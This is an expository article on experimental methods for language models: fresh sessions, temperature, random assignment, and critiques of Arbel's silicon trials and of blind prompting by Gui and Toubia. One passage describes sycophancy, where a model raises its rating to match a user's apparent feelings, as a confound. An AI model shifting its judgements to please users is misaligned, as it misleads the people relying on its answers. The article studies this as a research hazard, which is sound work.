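# Randomised experiments on language models in fresh sessions

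## Sessions, random assignment and the errors they are meant to remove

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more, a word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation it produces. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers in economics, psychology, marketing and law have run experiments on these models with methods borrowed from experiments on people. Some want to forecast human behaviour cheaply. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a model whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at eleven different prices, and compared its answers with those of about a thousand people. Others study the model itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets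 Large Language Models*, measured how consistent four models were in dividing money.

A common plan for such an experiment is to write two versions of a question, send each to the model many times, always in a new session with no record of earlier ones, and compare the average answers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model judges carelessness more harshly when most people take the relevant precaution. The prompt (the text sent to the model) describes a cyclist who rides home after dark without lights and knocks down a pedestrian, and asks for a rating of the cyclist's negligence from 0 to 10. In one version, 10% of cyclists in the town use lights, and in the other, 90% do. Each version is called a condition. The cyclist example is invented, but its outline follows a negligence experiment that the law professor Arbel (2025) ran on several commercial and open models in *The Generative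 Reasonable Person*.

### What happens in one call

Researchers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a script send requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using the company's Claude models, shows a minimal example. The request names a model, limits the length of the answer and contains one user message, a two-word greeting. The reply contains the answer, the reason the model stopped, and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the request and the answer, here 12 and 6. A request can also include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Many researchers use the system prompt for a persona, a description of a person for the model to play.

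The context consists of the instructions, the message and the answer generated so far. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, calls the maximum length of this context the "context window", and counts towards it the tokens that some models use to reason before they answer. The model has only its weights and the context to work with. If the prompt describes a street without saying whether it was lit, the model has no record in which to look this up.

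The model's answer is generated by random draws. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With score z_i for token i and temperature T, the probability of that token is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. If the rating 6 has a probability of 0.60 and the rating 7 has 0.40 in the 10% condition at temperature 1, then the probability of 6 is about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.55 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, nearly every call returns 6.

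Temperature can therefore change the size of the result. If the 90% condition shifts the probabilities slightly, to 0.45 for a 6 and 0.55 for a 7, the two averages at temperature 1 are 6.40 and 6.55, a gap of 0.15. At temperature 0, the same model returns 6 in one condition and 7 in the other, a gap of 1. Researchers have no agreed setting. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies and found three that used 0, five that used 1 and one that used 0.7. Two more tried several values and saw no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring but limited evidence. Using the default does not standardise the setting either, because it was 1 for the GPT-4o model that Wang's team tested and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3.

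Researchers who want to average a model's answers need those answers to vary. Gui and Toubia set the temperature to 1, drew 50 answers for each combination of product and price, and took the share of "purchase" answers as the probability of buying. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on openly available models. Bose set the temperature to 0.7 for the same reason and acknowledges that the choice was ad hoc.

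### Why the next call starts empty

OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", meaning that a request carries nothing over from the one before. Anthropic tells developers that to continue a conversation, they have to send the whole of it again with every new message. The model seems to remember earlier messages only because it receives them again. Developers can also write a reply themselves and label it as the model's own, and the model will continue from there.

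A human subject who rates the cyclist on Monday brings that experience to Tuesday's session. A call to a model does not change the model in this way, because it uses the weights without altering them. Developers change the weights through training, a separate process, and OpenAI states that it does not train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent. Two calls therefore share the effects of training but not each other's output.

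A session is one exchange, from an empty context to the model's answer. Both companies also offer ways to continue a conversation on their own servers, and some chat products have a memory feature, but a plain API request starts fresh unless the caller asks for continuity. A researcher who doesn't ask for it can open ten thousand sessions, assign one condition to each, and be sure that no answer from one session entered the context of another.

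### What random assignment adds

Random assignment means that chance alone decides which subject gets which condition. It is a different thing from random sampling, where chance decides who takes part in the first place. If Y is the rating, the treatment effect is

E[Y | condition B] − E[Y | condition A],

where E stands for the average. For the cyclist, it is the average rating when 90% of cyclists use lights minus the average rating when 10% do.

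An example with people shows why conditions are assigned at random. Each person has two potential ratings, one for each condition, and the researcher observes only one of them. Suppose 100 harsh raters would give the cyclist a 6 in the 10% condition and an 8 in the 90% condition, while 100 lenient raters would give a 2 and a 4. The true effect is 2 points for everybody. If people choose their own group, and 80 of the harsh raters and 20 of the lenient ones choose the 90% version, that group averages 7.2 and the other averages 2.8. The gap of 4.4 is more than twice the true effect because the groups contain different mixes of harsh and lenient raters. A coin toss would put about 50 of each kind in each group, for averages of roughly 6 in the 90% condition and 4 in the 10% condition. The groups can still differ by chance, but these differences favour neither condition systematically and tend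 to shrink as the groups grow. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on harshness or any other trait, each group's average estimates the average that everyone would have given under that condition, so the difference between the two averages estimates the effect the condition causes.

One subject's condition must also not affect another subject's answer, a requirement statisticians call the absence of interference. If people in the waiting room talk, someone with the 10% version may hear about the 90% version and adjust their answer. Wang and colleagues list preventing communication between subjects among the standing rules of experimental economics. The conditions must also differ only in the way the researcher intended. If the 90% version also mentioned that the town requires lights by law, nobody could tell whether the custom or the law raised the rating.

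Sessions with a model meet some of these requirements more easily than others. Communication between subjects is simple to rule out. The groups are balanced almost automatically, because a fresh session has no temperament, history or mood before its prompt arrives. Random assignment is still needed where sessions play different personas, or where the provider might alter the model during data collection. The requirement that nothing else should change with the condition is harder to meet. A human subject has a background that exists before the experiment and is the same whichever condition is assigned. Gui and Toubia point out that the prompt creates a simulated subject and its surroundings, and the prompt contains the condition. Random assignment cannot balance the simulated subject's traits because they do not exist until after the condition is assigned.

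### One condition or several

Each subject meets one condition in a between-subjects design and all of them in a within-subjects design. In the survey of the two designs that economists know best, Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012) found merits in each and advised researchers to choose according to the question. A within-subjects design needs fewer participants for a precise estimate because each person's ratings are compared with their own. If a harsh rater gives a 6 in one condition and an 8 in the other, subtracting one rating from the other removes the harshness and leaves the 2-point effect.

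When a subject sees both versions, the first answer can influence the second. The textbook chapter *Experimental Design* describes these carryover effects and their usual remedy, counterbalancing, in which some subjects see the conditions in one order and the rest in another. Counterbalancing spreads the influence of order evenly over the conditions, but subjects can still notice that only the percentage changed.

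In experiments on language models, a within-subjects design becomes a shared session, which puts several conditions or questions into one context, and a between-subjects design becomes a between-session design. The questions in a shared session can all go in a single prompt, or they can be asked one after another with the earlier answers still in the context. Wang and colleagues compared these two forms on a set of 25 budget decisions and scored each run from 0 to 1 for economic rationality, meaning how closely the choices fitted a consistent set of preferences. Putting all 25 decisions into one prompt significantly lowered the scores of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but made no significant difference to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The result shows that the arrangement of questions within a session changes some models' answers, but it does not measure the effect of sharing a context,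 because both forms share one.

Statelessness also lets a researcher give the same persona the 10% version in one session and the 90% version in another, without either answer influencing the other. This keeps the paired comparison of a within-subjects design but removes carryover, which no laboratory can do with people. Arbel used this design for the negligence experiment.

### Four ways for the rating to go wrong

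The cyclist's rating is meant to measure the model's latent sensitivity, which is its stable tendency to judge more or less harshly as a precaution becomes more common. Several other processes can produce the same ratings.

A large model may recall its answer from its training text, a problem researchers also call contamination. That text includes law textbooks, court decisions and, quite possibly, the published experiment that the researcher is repeating. A rating of 7 may then come from a passage on what negligence law requires. Arbel compares this to a student memorising the answer key instead of learning the formulas. Bose extends the worry from legal doctrine to psychology, where the training text describes famous experiments in detail, along with the results people expect from them.

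The model may also shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, which is called sycophancy. Suppose the prompt opens by saying that an unlit cyclist injured the user's mother last winter, and the negligence rating rises from 5 to 8. The mother's injury has no bearing on how negligent the cyclist being rated was. Bose cites work that traces sycophancy to preference optimisation, a stage of training that rewards the kind of answer people rate highly.

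A demand effect is a change in behaviour caused by the subject's guess about the purpose of the study, and it can occur even when the user expresses no opinion. If a short story about an accident includes the exact share of cyclists with lights, the reader may infer that the share ought to count and rate accordingly. Arbel treats demand effects and sycophancy as a single threat, but although they overlap, they call for different precautions. Deleting the sentence about the user's mother removes the plea for sympathy, but the percentage has to stay because the experiment is testing its effect.

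Finally, a model's answer can be influenced by an earlier answer in the same context. A model that rated the cyclist 6 in the 10% version and then reads the 90% version in the same session may repeat the 6 to be consistent, or may go up to 9 because only the percentage has visibly changed. Either way, we can't tell from the second rating what the model would have answered without the first. Separate sessions remove this error completely. They also remove one strong clue to the study's purpose, because the model no longer sees both versions side by side. But a remark about the user's mother influences the model as much in a fresh session as in a long one, and a textbook passage stored in the weights is available in every session.

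### Where the worry about demand comes from

Long before there were language models, psychologists knew that subjects try to guess what an experiment is testing. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" to mean all the cues that convey the hypothesis to the subject, including campus rumour, the wording of the invitation, the laboratory and the procedure itself. He had noticed how much people would do once they heard the word "experiment". When acquaintances agreed to do him a favour and were then told to do five push-ups, they asked why. Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment and were given the same task, asked where. In another trial, subjects added up rows of random digits, tore each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and started on the next, and they tended to keep going for hours. Orne notes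 that these trials were informal, with three or four people in a group. He argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they try to be a "good subject" by confirming what they think the hypothesis is.

In a more formal experiment, Orne separated the cues from the treatment. Research on sensory deprivation had reported striking effects from cutting people off from sights and sounds. Orne kept the trappings of that research, including release forms and a red panic button, but left out the deprivation. Subjects spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. A control group spent the same time there without the button and were told that they were only controls. The groups differed in the direction the cues suggested on 13 of 14 measures, and 6 of those differences were significant at the lenient 10% level. The control group had ten people, so the effect sizes are not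 very reliable, but the cues alone had produced part of what others had credited to the treatment.

Two of his observations are awkward to apply to models. He thought the strongest cues were those that convey the purpose of the experiment without being obvious, since subjects who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may lean the other way in an effort to be honest. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a demand effect always inflates the result. He also held that no experiment can be free of demand characteristics, because people will form some hypothesis from however little they have. He recommended measuring the influence of demand characteristics, for instance by describing the procedure to people who had not gone through it and asking them what the study was meant to show.

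### Three positions on fresh sessions

Arbel argues that randomly assigning fresh sessions to conditions, and looking only at the difference between conditions, can separate a model's latent sensitivity from recited doctrine and from sycophancy. Gui and Toubia argue that a blind prompt, which shows a single condition and conceals the experiment, leads the model to fill in unstated details differently in each condition. They recommend disclosing what is being randomised and over what range. Bose argues that a model trained on accounts of the classic experiments may produce the human pattern because it recognises the set-up or recalls the result, and that studies must be designed to distinguish these explanations from real susceptibility.

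Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments and arithmetic can at least partly settle. Does a recalled answer cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other? Can a session that contains only the 90% version still reveal what the researcher hopes to find? What else changes in the imagined town when the share of cyclists with lights goes from 10% to 90%? How many subjects has the researcher tested if ten thousand sessions all run on the same weights? Would the effect remain if the story were reworded?

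## The case for treating each fresh session as a separate subject

Arbel came to this design from a practical problem in law. Courts regularly have to decide what a "reasonable person" would have done or understood, and judges have few ways to find out what ordinary people think. His main example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a 1999 case about a television advertisement that offered prizes, including a fighter jet, for "Pepsi points". Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim because she thought no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement for an offer. She had only her own intuition about the teenagers Pepsi was addressing. A survey or a mock jury might have helped, but a full mock trial can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Arbel wants to know whether language models could supply a cheap first estimate, since their training text includes much everyday talk about blame, promises and fairness.

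Arbel has reason to expect that the models learned something general from all this talk. The larger version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 tokens per weight. A model of that size cannot store everything word for word, so training must compress the text into patterns. Arbel hopes that these include the patterns by which people judge carelessness. The arithmetic makes such compression plausible for most of the training text, but a model may also have stored particular passages, especially ones that occur many times.

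### Why a direct question is not enough

Arbel objects that asking a model what it has learned about reasonableness tests recall. *Leonard v. PepsiCo* appears in eight of the fifteen contracts textbooks sampled in one survey, so a model that calls the advertisement an obvious joke may be repeating the judge. A model can also recite the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose cost, B, is lower than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. We can't infer from this how the model would rate the unlit cyclist.

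A researcher can instead invent a case that no textbook contains. The model then has no stored verdict to repeat, but the wording of the question may suggest which answer the researcher wants. Showing the model two versions of the case together makes this worse, because the model can also adjust its ratings to fit each other.

The usual remedy is to assign different subjects to conditions at random, but this seems impossible with a single model that still has its last answer in the context. Arbel addresses this by treating each fresh API session as a different subject. He calls the result a "silicon randomized controlled trial", after the standard method for testing medicines.

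### Separate sessions, differences and personas

The design relies on three mechanisms that guard against different errors. One is statelessness, which prevents one session's answer from influencing another's. Arbel describes this as statistical independence, although all sessions with one model run on the same weights.

Arbel also looks at differences between conditions instead of the ratings themselves. He counts a model as aligned with human judgement if its ratings move in the same direction as people's ratings when the condition changes. This avoids deciding whether a model's 6 out of 10 means the same as a person's 6. He believes it also deals with what a model remembers from its training. For example, a model may have learned from court decisions that careful people salt icy pavements, which may make it harsh towards anyone who doesn't. If it is equally harsh in both conditions, the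 harshness cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other.

Personas are meant to make the answers more realistic and varied. One of Arbel's sample personas is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans towards the Democrats. The prompt also includes her income bracket, her religion, an IQ of 102 and a warm, steady temperament, with an instruction to answer from her perspective. Arbel expects a model in its default role of helpful assistant to sound like an expert, and hopes that a persona will move it towards lay opinion. He treats whether it does as an open question, and runs every experiment both with and without personas.

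He used eight models from different companies, all recent at the time: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral Medium and Qwen 3 Max. He chose three published studies of lay judgement for the human side of the comparison.

### The negligence experiment on people

Legal scholars disagree about what makes conduct reasonable. Some think it depends on what other people do. Others think it depends on whether the precaution was worth its cost, a view that is influential among economists of law. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) tested which of these matters to ordinary people. He recruited 99 US residents through an online platform and asked them to act as jurors in four short cases.

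In one vignette, a haulage company buys older chemical trucks without reinforced sides. A car swerves into one of them, and its driver suffers severe burns in the explosion. Participants learned that either 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have bought the reinforced trucks. They also learned that the reinforcement would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000. Under the Hand formula, it was worth buying only at the lower cost. Each participant saw each of the four combinations of percentage and cost once, in a different vignette each time. The screen also showed a Delaware jury instruction that defines negligence as a lack of "ordinary care".

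Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into what he calls a 21-point scale, from 0 for a completely confident "not negligent" to 21 for a completely confident "negligent". The average was 15.25 when 90% of companies would have taken the precaution and 10.27 when 10% would have, a difference of 4.98 points. Cost made a difference of only 1.11 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.134).

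Jaeger's participants saw several cases in a row, so a jump from 10% in one case to 90% in the next could have drawn their attention to the percentage. Jaeger therefore repeated the analysis using only the first case each person saw, and the difference grew slightly, from 4.98 to 6.0 points. A person's first case is also the closest human equivalent of a fresh session, so 6.0 is arguably the better benchmark for Arbel's models.

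Jaeger also worried that he had given custom an unfair advantage, because the percentages differed by a factor of nine between conditions and the costs by only a factor of three. In a second experiment, with 111 new participants, he made the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times as much. Custom still made a difference of 3.02 points. Cost still didn't matter, and its 0.18-point difference was in the wrong direction.

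### The same cases with models

Arbel gave these cases to seven of his models. He created 99 personas to match Jaeger's 99 participants. Each persona judged four vignettes, one for each combination of percentage and cost, with each vignette in a separate session. Arbel planned 5,544 trials (7 models × 99 personas × 4 vignettes, run once with the personas and once without) and obtained usable answers from 5,529.

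The table shows the effects in points on Jaeger's scale. A positive number means a harsher judgement when the precaution was common, or when it was worth its cost.

| | Common practice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| People, second experiment | 3.02 | −0.18 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

With personas, the models responded about twice as strongly to common practice as to cost. Arbel treats this ordering as the main result because people showed it too. Six of the seven models showed it individually, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven judged the defendant significantly more harshly when the precaution was common.

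The effect sizes match much less well. The models' response to common practice was nearly twice the human effect in the first experiment and more than three times the effect in the second. Some models came closer. Mistral Medium moved by 7.42 points for common practice and 1.69 for cost, and Gemini moved by 6.23 points for common practice, which is within the margin of error of Jaeger's first experiment. But the two human experiments differ by almost two points, so matching one of them to within a point is not a very demanding test.

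The effect of cost is harder to interpret. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost ought to matter. Alternatively, people may care about cost a little, and Jaeger's sample may have been too small to show it. A later paper, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger 2025), gives the second explanation some support. It concludes that cost-justification influences lay judgements to a degree, but that the probability of harm influences them most. Even so, an effect of 4.41 points is well above the range of −0.35 to 2.56 points that Arbel calculates for people in the first experiment. Legal texts probably explain at least part of the excess.

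The personas reduced the models' response to cost from 6.75 to 4.41 points, which brought it closer to the human result, but raised their response to common practice, already higher than the human result, from 8.50 to 9.71. Without personas, common practice outweighed cost by only about 1.3 to 1, so the order of importance that Arbel emphasises is much clearer in role-play than in the models' default answers. He thinks personas may activate lay patterns of judgement in the model, but says he cannot rule out that they merely add random noise.

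The replication is also incomplete, because Arbel takes his human benchmark from the first experiment and reports no model version of the second, which used a wider gap in cost. The wider gap should make no difference under a strict economic rule, which depends only on whether the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, but a judge who weighs cost intuitively could well respond to it. People barely reacted to cost in either experiment, so the objection that the first gap was too narrow was easy to dismiss for them. The models did react to cost, and a wider gap might have changed which factor had the larger effect.

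### Consent obtained by a lie

Arbel's second experiment comes from *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020), a study of how people think about consent when somebody has been deceived. In the version Arbel used, a customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip. He doesn't much care what the product is, because he intends to give it to charity. In one condition, the clerk tells him that he is buying a bicycle when it is a camera. This is an "essential" lie, about what the product is. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but falsely says that it earns points. This is a "material" lie, about a term the customer cares about.

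Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him. On average, they thought the lie about points mattered more than the lie about the product (6.31 against 5.46). Yet they also thought the customer had consented more when the lie was about points (4.72 against 3.68). Most people would expect a lie that matters more to the victim to reduce his consent more.

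For the silicon version, Arbel created 202 personas and assigned each at random to one of the two lies. Each persona kept the same lie with all eight models, whereas in the negligence experiment every persona went through all the combinations. Running the 202 personas on the eight models, with and without the persona description, gave 3,232 judgements.

With personas, the models also rated the lie about points as more important, by 1.40 points compared with 0.85 for people. They rated consent higher in that case too, but by only 0.35 points, compared with 1.04 for people. Seven of the eight models moved in the same direction as people on consent, and seven did so on importance. Arbel considers each count unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.035), using a test that treats every model as an independent case.

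The models' ratings of consent were far below people's in both conditions, at 2.08 for the lie about the product and 2.42 for the lie about points. Ratings this close to the bottom of the scale leave little room for a difference, so the smaller effect is not surprising. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to say that a deceived person consented, but his experiment cannot test this. Without personas, about 73% of the ratings of how much the lie about points mattered were 7, the highest possible. Personas reduced this to about 42%.

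Each session in this experiment produced ratings of both consent and importance, so either rating could have influenced the other even though every session started fresh. If the model had adjusted one rating to fit the other, it would presumably have rated the more important lie as leaving less consent, but the opposite happened. Such adjustment therefore seems unlikely to explain the combined pattern, though it could have changed the size of either effect.

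### A hidden fee

The third study, unlike the other two, has no experimental manipulation beyond the assignment of personas. It uses a case from *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019). A consumer hears from a salesperson and reads on a flyer that a service has no fee. He later discovers that he is charged $2.99 each time his payment goes through, which the small print allows. Respondents rated how far he had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it.

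Furth-Matzkin and Sommers describe a "formalistic intuition" among consumers that a contract's terms prevail even after a deception. They put the same questions to lay people and to people trained at elite law schools, so Arbel could compare his models with both groups. All eight models rated enforceability highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest. Both groups of people gave the same order, so the order alone cannot show which group's judgement a model has picked up.

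Arbel therefore measured how close each model's three average ratings were to those of the two groups. Five models were closer to the lay group and three to the lawyers, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). Personas moved six of the eight models closer to the lay ratings. A regulator can learn something from this study about how a model uses a rating scale. But because the study compares levels, it lacks the protection that Arbel expects from comparing differences. A model that remembered the published averages would have an advantage, and there is no second condition to subtract to remove it.

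### What a conflict with legal doctrine can rule out

Arbel chose these studies because their results go against what he takes to be the textbook law of negligence, which puts the weighing of costs and benefits first and treats common practice only as evidence of what is reasonable. A model that merely recited the textbooks should respond more to cost than to common practice. When given personas, the models responded more to common practice, as people do. Arbel concludes that the models learned from the way people talk about carelessness, not only from what lawyers write about it.

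When two explanations predict the same answer, that answer can't show which is right, so a researcher needs a case where their predictions differ. If the textbook puts cost first and people put custom first, then a model that puts custom first is not just repeating the textbook.

How much this proves depends on how clearly the law disagrees with lay opinion. On negligence, they differ on how much weight each factor should get. Courts already accept common practice as evidence, so a model trained only on legal texts would also judge the defendant more harshly when 90% of companies take the precaution. Jaeger argues that tort law, which covers negligence, already relies partly on how people behave, and that a consistently economic standard would require substantial changes to the law. The larger effect of custom is therefore evidence against the explanation that the model is reciting the Hand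 formula, but weaker evidence against the explanation that it has learned from the whole mixture of cases, jury instructions and commentary.

The conflict is less clear for consent. Arbel relies on what Sommers calls the canonical view, that a lie about something material invalidates consent. But in a footnote he cites a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which consent fails if the victim was misled about the "essential character" of the conduct. A model that had learned this rule could reproduce the lay pattern without learning anything from lay people. Sommers suggests that the law may be following common sense about consent in many areas, and that the large disconnect is between common sense and the dominant philosophical conception. The consent result may therefore show that models depart from a theory of consent, but it is weak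 evidence of whether they depart from the law.

### Why it cannot rule out memory of the studies

Even if the lay pattern conflicted perfectly with legal doctrine, a model could still recall it from the studies that describe it. A model that had learned Jaeger's finding could put custom ahead of cost because it remembered that people do so. A model with a real sensitivity to custom would give the same answer, although the textbook predicts a different one. Choosing a result that would surprise a lawyer therefore does not help to separate recall of the published experiment from real sensitivity to custom.

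The models in Arbel's study could easily have been trained on the findings. Sommers published her article in 2020 and Jaeger published his in 2021, several years before the models appeared. Jaeger states his result in the abstract and prints the full vignettes in an appendix. Sommers also prints her experimental materials in an appendix. Two of Jaeger's vignettes are adapted from a 1998 study of punitive damages, so versions of them have been available even longer. Another, about a hay fire that spreads to a neighbour's land, is titled *Vaughan v. Menlove Farms*, after the 1837 English case in which, by Arbel's account, the reasonable person first appeared.

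Rewording the vignettes would have made it harder for a model to recognise them. Arbel acknowledges that models may have encountered the academic studies he replicates, and he recommends scenarios that are unlikely to appear in training data. But he doesn't say in the article that he reworded the cases. He writes that the negligence experiment "closely follows" Jaeger's design and that the contract study repeats the original as closely as possible. Staying close to the original makes sense in a replication, because a reworded case might produce a different result for reasons unrelated to memory. It also means that the replications don't follow his own advice about unfamiliar scenarios. Arbel has made his code and data public, so other researchers can use them to build new versions of the experiment.

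New versions of the negligence cases would be fairly easy to write by changing the company, the injury and the precaution. The consent case is harder, because the writer has to know which lies count as "essential". Choosing the lies that people think destroy consent would be circular. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. A linguistic test based on what somebody does "by" doing something else predicted people's judgements of consent, but one based on what somebody was "basically doing" did not.

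There is some evidence that Arbel's models were not simply repeating published results. Jaeger found no significant effect of cost, so a model that copied his findings should have ignored cost, but Arbel's models responded to it. Their consent ratings were also far from those in Sommers's study, so they were probably not reproducing her averages. But Arbel's standard for success requires only that the ratings move in the right direction, and a vague memory of the studies would be enough for that. A model that half remembered Jaeger's article and also knew the Hand formula might show a large effect of custom and a moderate effect of cost, which is roughly what Arbel found. His experiments cannot distinguish such partial recall from a general pattern learned from millions of ordinary conversations.

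### The limits Arbel accepts

Arbel first presents the method as a solution to both memorisation and demand effects, but at the end of his article he concedes that "we also cannot completely rule out all demand effects or other leakage". Fresh sessions hide the other condition, but every prompt still states a percentage that may hint at the purpose of the study. Jaeger's participants saw the same percentages. If these created a demand effect in people, a model that reproduced the human result could be reproducing that effect along with any real concern for custom. Arbel accepts the general point that faults in the original studies would undermine his comparison, and adds that some of the agreement could be due to chance because he tested so many models.

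He thinks the method is better at showing which factors matter than how much they matter. A regulator could use it to choose the more promising of two warning labels, but should not trust it to predict that a label will raise an average rating from 3.2 to 3.8. For important decisions, he recommends checking the models against surveys of real people. New kinds of question need the same check, because success with three studies doesn't guarantee success with a fourth. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to reproduce how jurors treat redacted confessions.

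## The case that hiding the comparison distorts it

Arbel attributes the difference between two averages to the one detail he changed in the prompt. Gui and Toubia argue that this inference is unreliable when each session sees a single condition, because the model fills in the simulated subject's details only after reading that condition. When the researcher changes the price of a product, the model may also change its assumptions about the shopper's income, the prices the shopper remembers and the shop itself.

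The cyclist example has the same weakness. The prompt includes the share of cyclists who use lights, but not whether the law requires lights, how dark the roads are or how often cyclists get hurt. A real town where 90% of cyclists use lights probably differs from one where 10% do in all these ways. If the model's ratings reflect such differences, the gap between the two ratings includes the effects of an imagined law and dark roads, and the researcher will mistake the whole gap for the effect of custom.

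### Setting a price and observing one

Economists know this problem from sales records. Cola costs more at an airport than in a supermarket, but airport customers can't easily shop elsewhere, so their purchases don't show that a supermarket could charge the same. Sales records give P(Y | price), the probability of a purchase, Y, among shoppers who happen to find the product at a given price. An experiment with random prices measures P(Y | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when somebody sets the price and changes nothing else. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

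Gui and Toubia also put the difference into an equation, Y = βD + U, where D is the price, β is its causal effect and U is everything else that affects the purchase. A researcher who compares purchases at different prices finds a slope of β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D). The added term is zero only if U is uncorrelated with the price. Suppose each extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, and each extra dollar on a rival brand raises it by 10 points. If the model's answers reflect a rival price that rises by 80 cents for every dollar added to the product's price, the researcher will find a drop of only 2 points per dollar, and running more sessions will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

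Language models learn mostly from text about the world as it is, where prices vary along with many other things. Gui and Toubia therefore think it plausible that a model shown a single price will answer as if the price were one found in a shop rather than one set by an experimenter.

They trace the problem to what they call an ambiguous prompting strategy. A prompting strategy, s, turns each question, q, into a prompt, p. It is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt, so that s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p. For example, a blind prompt about a product at $5 fits both "what happens if someone sets the price to $5?" and "what happens when the price is $5?". Any model that answers q₁ correctly, however capable it is, must get q₂ wrong, because it receives the same text and so gives the same answer.

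The proof is sound, but a researcher who only wants to know what happens when someone sets the price doesn't need the model to get the other question right. The proof doesn't show which question a model answers, so the case against blind prompts must depend on experiments.

### What the model assumed about the shop

In their grocery experiment, Gui and Toubia varied the price of each of the 40 products from zero to twice its regular price on Walmart's website, in steps of 20%. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, whether it would buy each product at each price, and collected 22,000 answers in total.

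They also asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase of the product and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date, even though an experimenter changing a price tag would change none of these.

For comparison, Gui and Toubia recruited 1,000 people from a panel chosen to represent the US population, and excluded nine under rules set in advance. Each person answered one question about each product, at a random price. People were less willing to buy as the price rose. The model's average curve was an inverted U, with fewer purchases at very low prices than at moderate ones. The curve kept this shape when they left out the price of zero, which would rarely have appeared in the model's training text.

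The assumed rival price can explain why the model's curve is too flat, because a low price is less of a bargain if the competing brand is cheap as well. It doesn't easily explain why the model bought less at the lowest prices, but the assumed expiry date might, since a shopper has good reason to avoid milk that is about to go off. However, Gui and Toubia asked the model for these details in separate prompts from the ones that produced the demand curve, so we have to infer that the same assumptions influenced its purchases.

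People may also fill in missing details. A survey respondent who reads that a 12-pack of Coca-Cola costs $1.65 could wonder what is wrong with it. Random assignment balances respondents' incomes and habits across prices, but it doesn't control what they imagine about the shop. So the problem with details of the shop may be that the model fills them in differently from people. The claim that random assignment fails is stronger for the shopper's own traits, such as what they paid last time, because a real person's traits are set before the experiment assigns a price.

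Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, concentrate on these personal traits. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two automated health coaches. One coach asks technical questions about exercise, so the model may play a serious athlete. The other keeps the conversation general, and the model may play somebody less active. If the man reports more satisfaction with the second coach, we can't tell whether that coach is better or the model is playing a man who is easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person "user drift".

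To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask about a trait that the condition could not have changed in a real person, such as race, and compare the answers across conditions. The distance between two conditions is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the proportions giving each answer. For example, if a simulated juror in the cyclist case claims to be a cyclist in 40% of sessions under one condition and 25% under the other, the distance is 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Some distance will appear by chance in any finite sample, but Lin and colleagues report evidence of drift in several major families of open and commercial models, so the problem isn't confined to gpt-4o-mini.

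The unwanted change can be unrelated to the intended one. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives an example in which changing only the user's attitude to risk in a prompt can also change the phone-case colour the model chooses.

### Why more detail helps and then harms

To see whether stating the missing details would fix the problem, Gui and Toubia created 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household, and used the same personas at every price. This improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it.

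They then fixed the price of a competing brand in the Coca-Cola prompt at $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola at $8.26 or less and refused it at any higher price. Real customers don't all behave like this, because some ignore the other brand and others prefer Coca-Cola. Gui and Toubia attribute the sudden drop in purchases to focalism, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever the question mentions. They had set the temperature to 0 for these decisions, which turns a slight preference into a definite answer and may have made the drop sharper.

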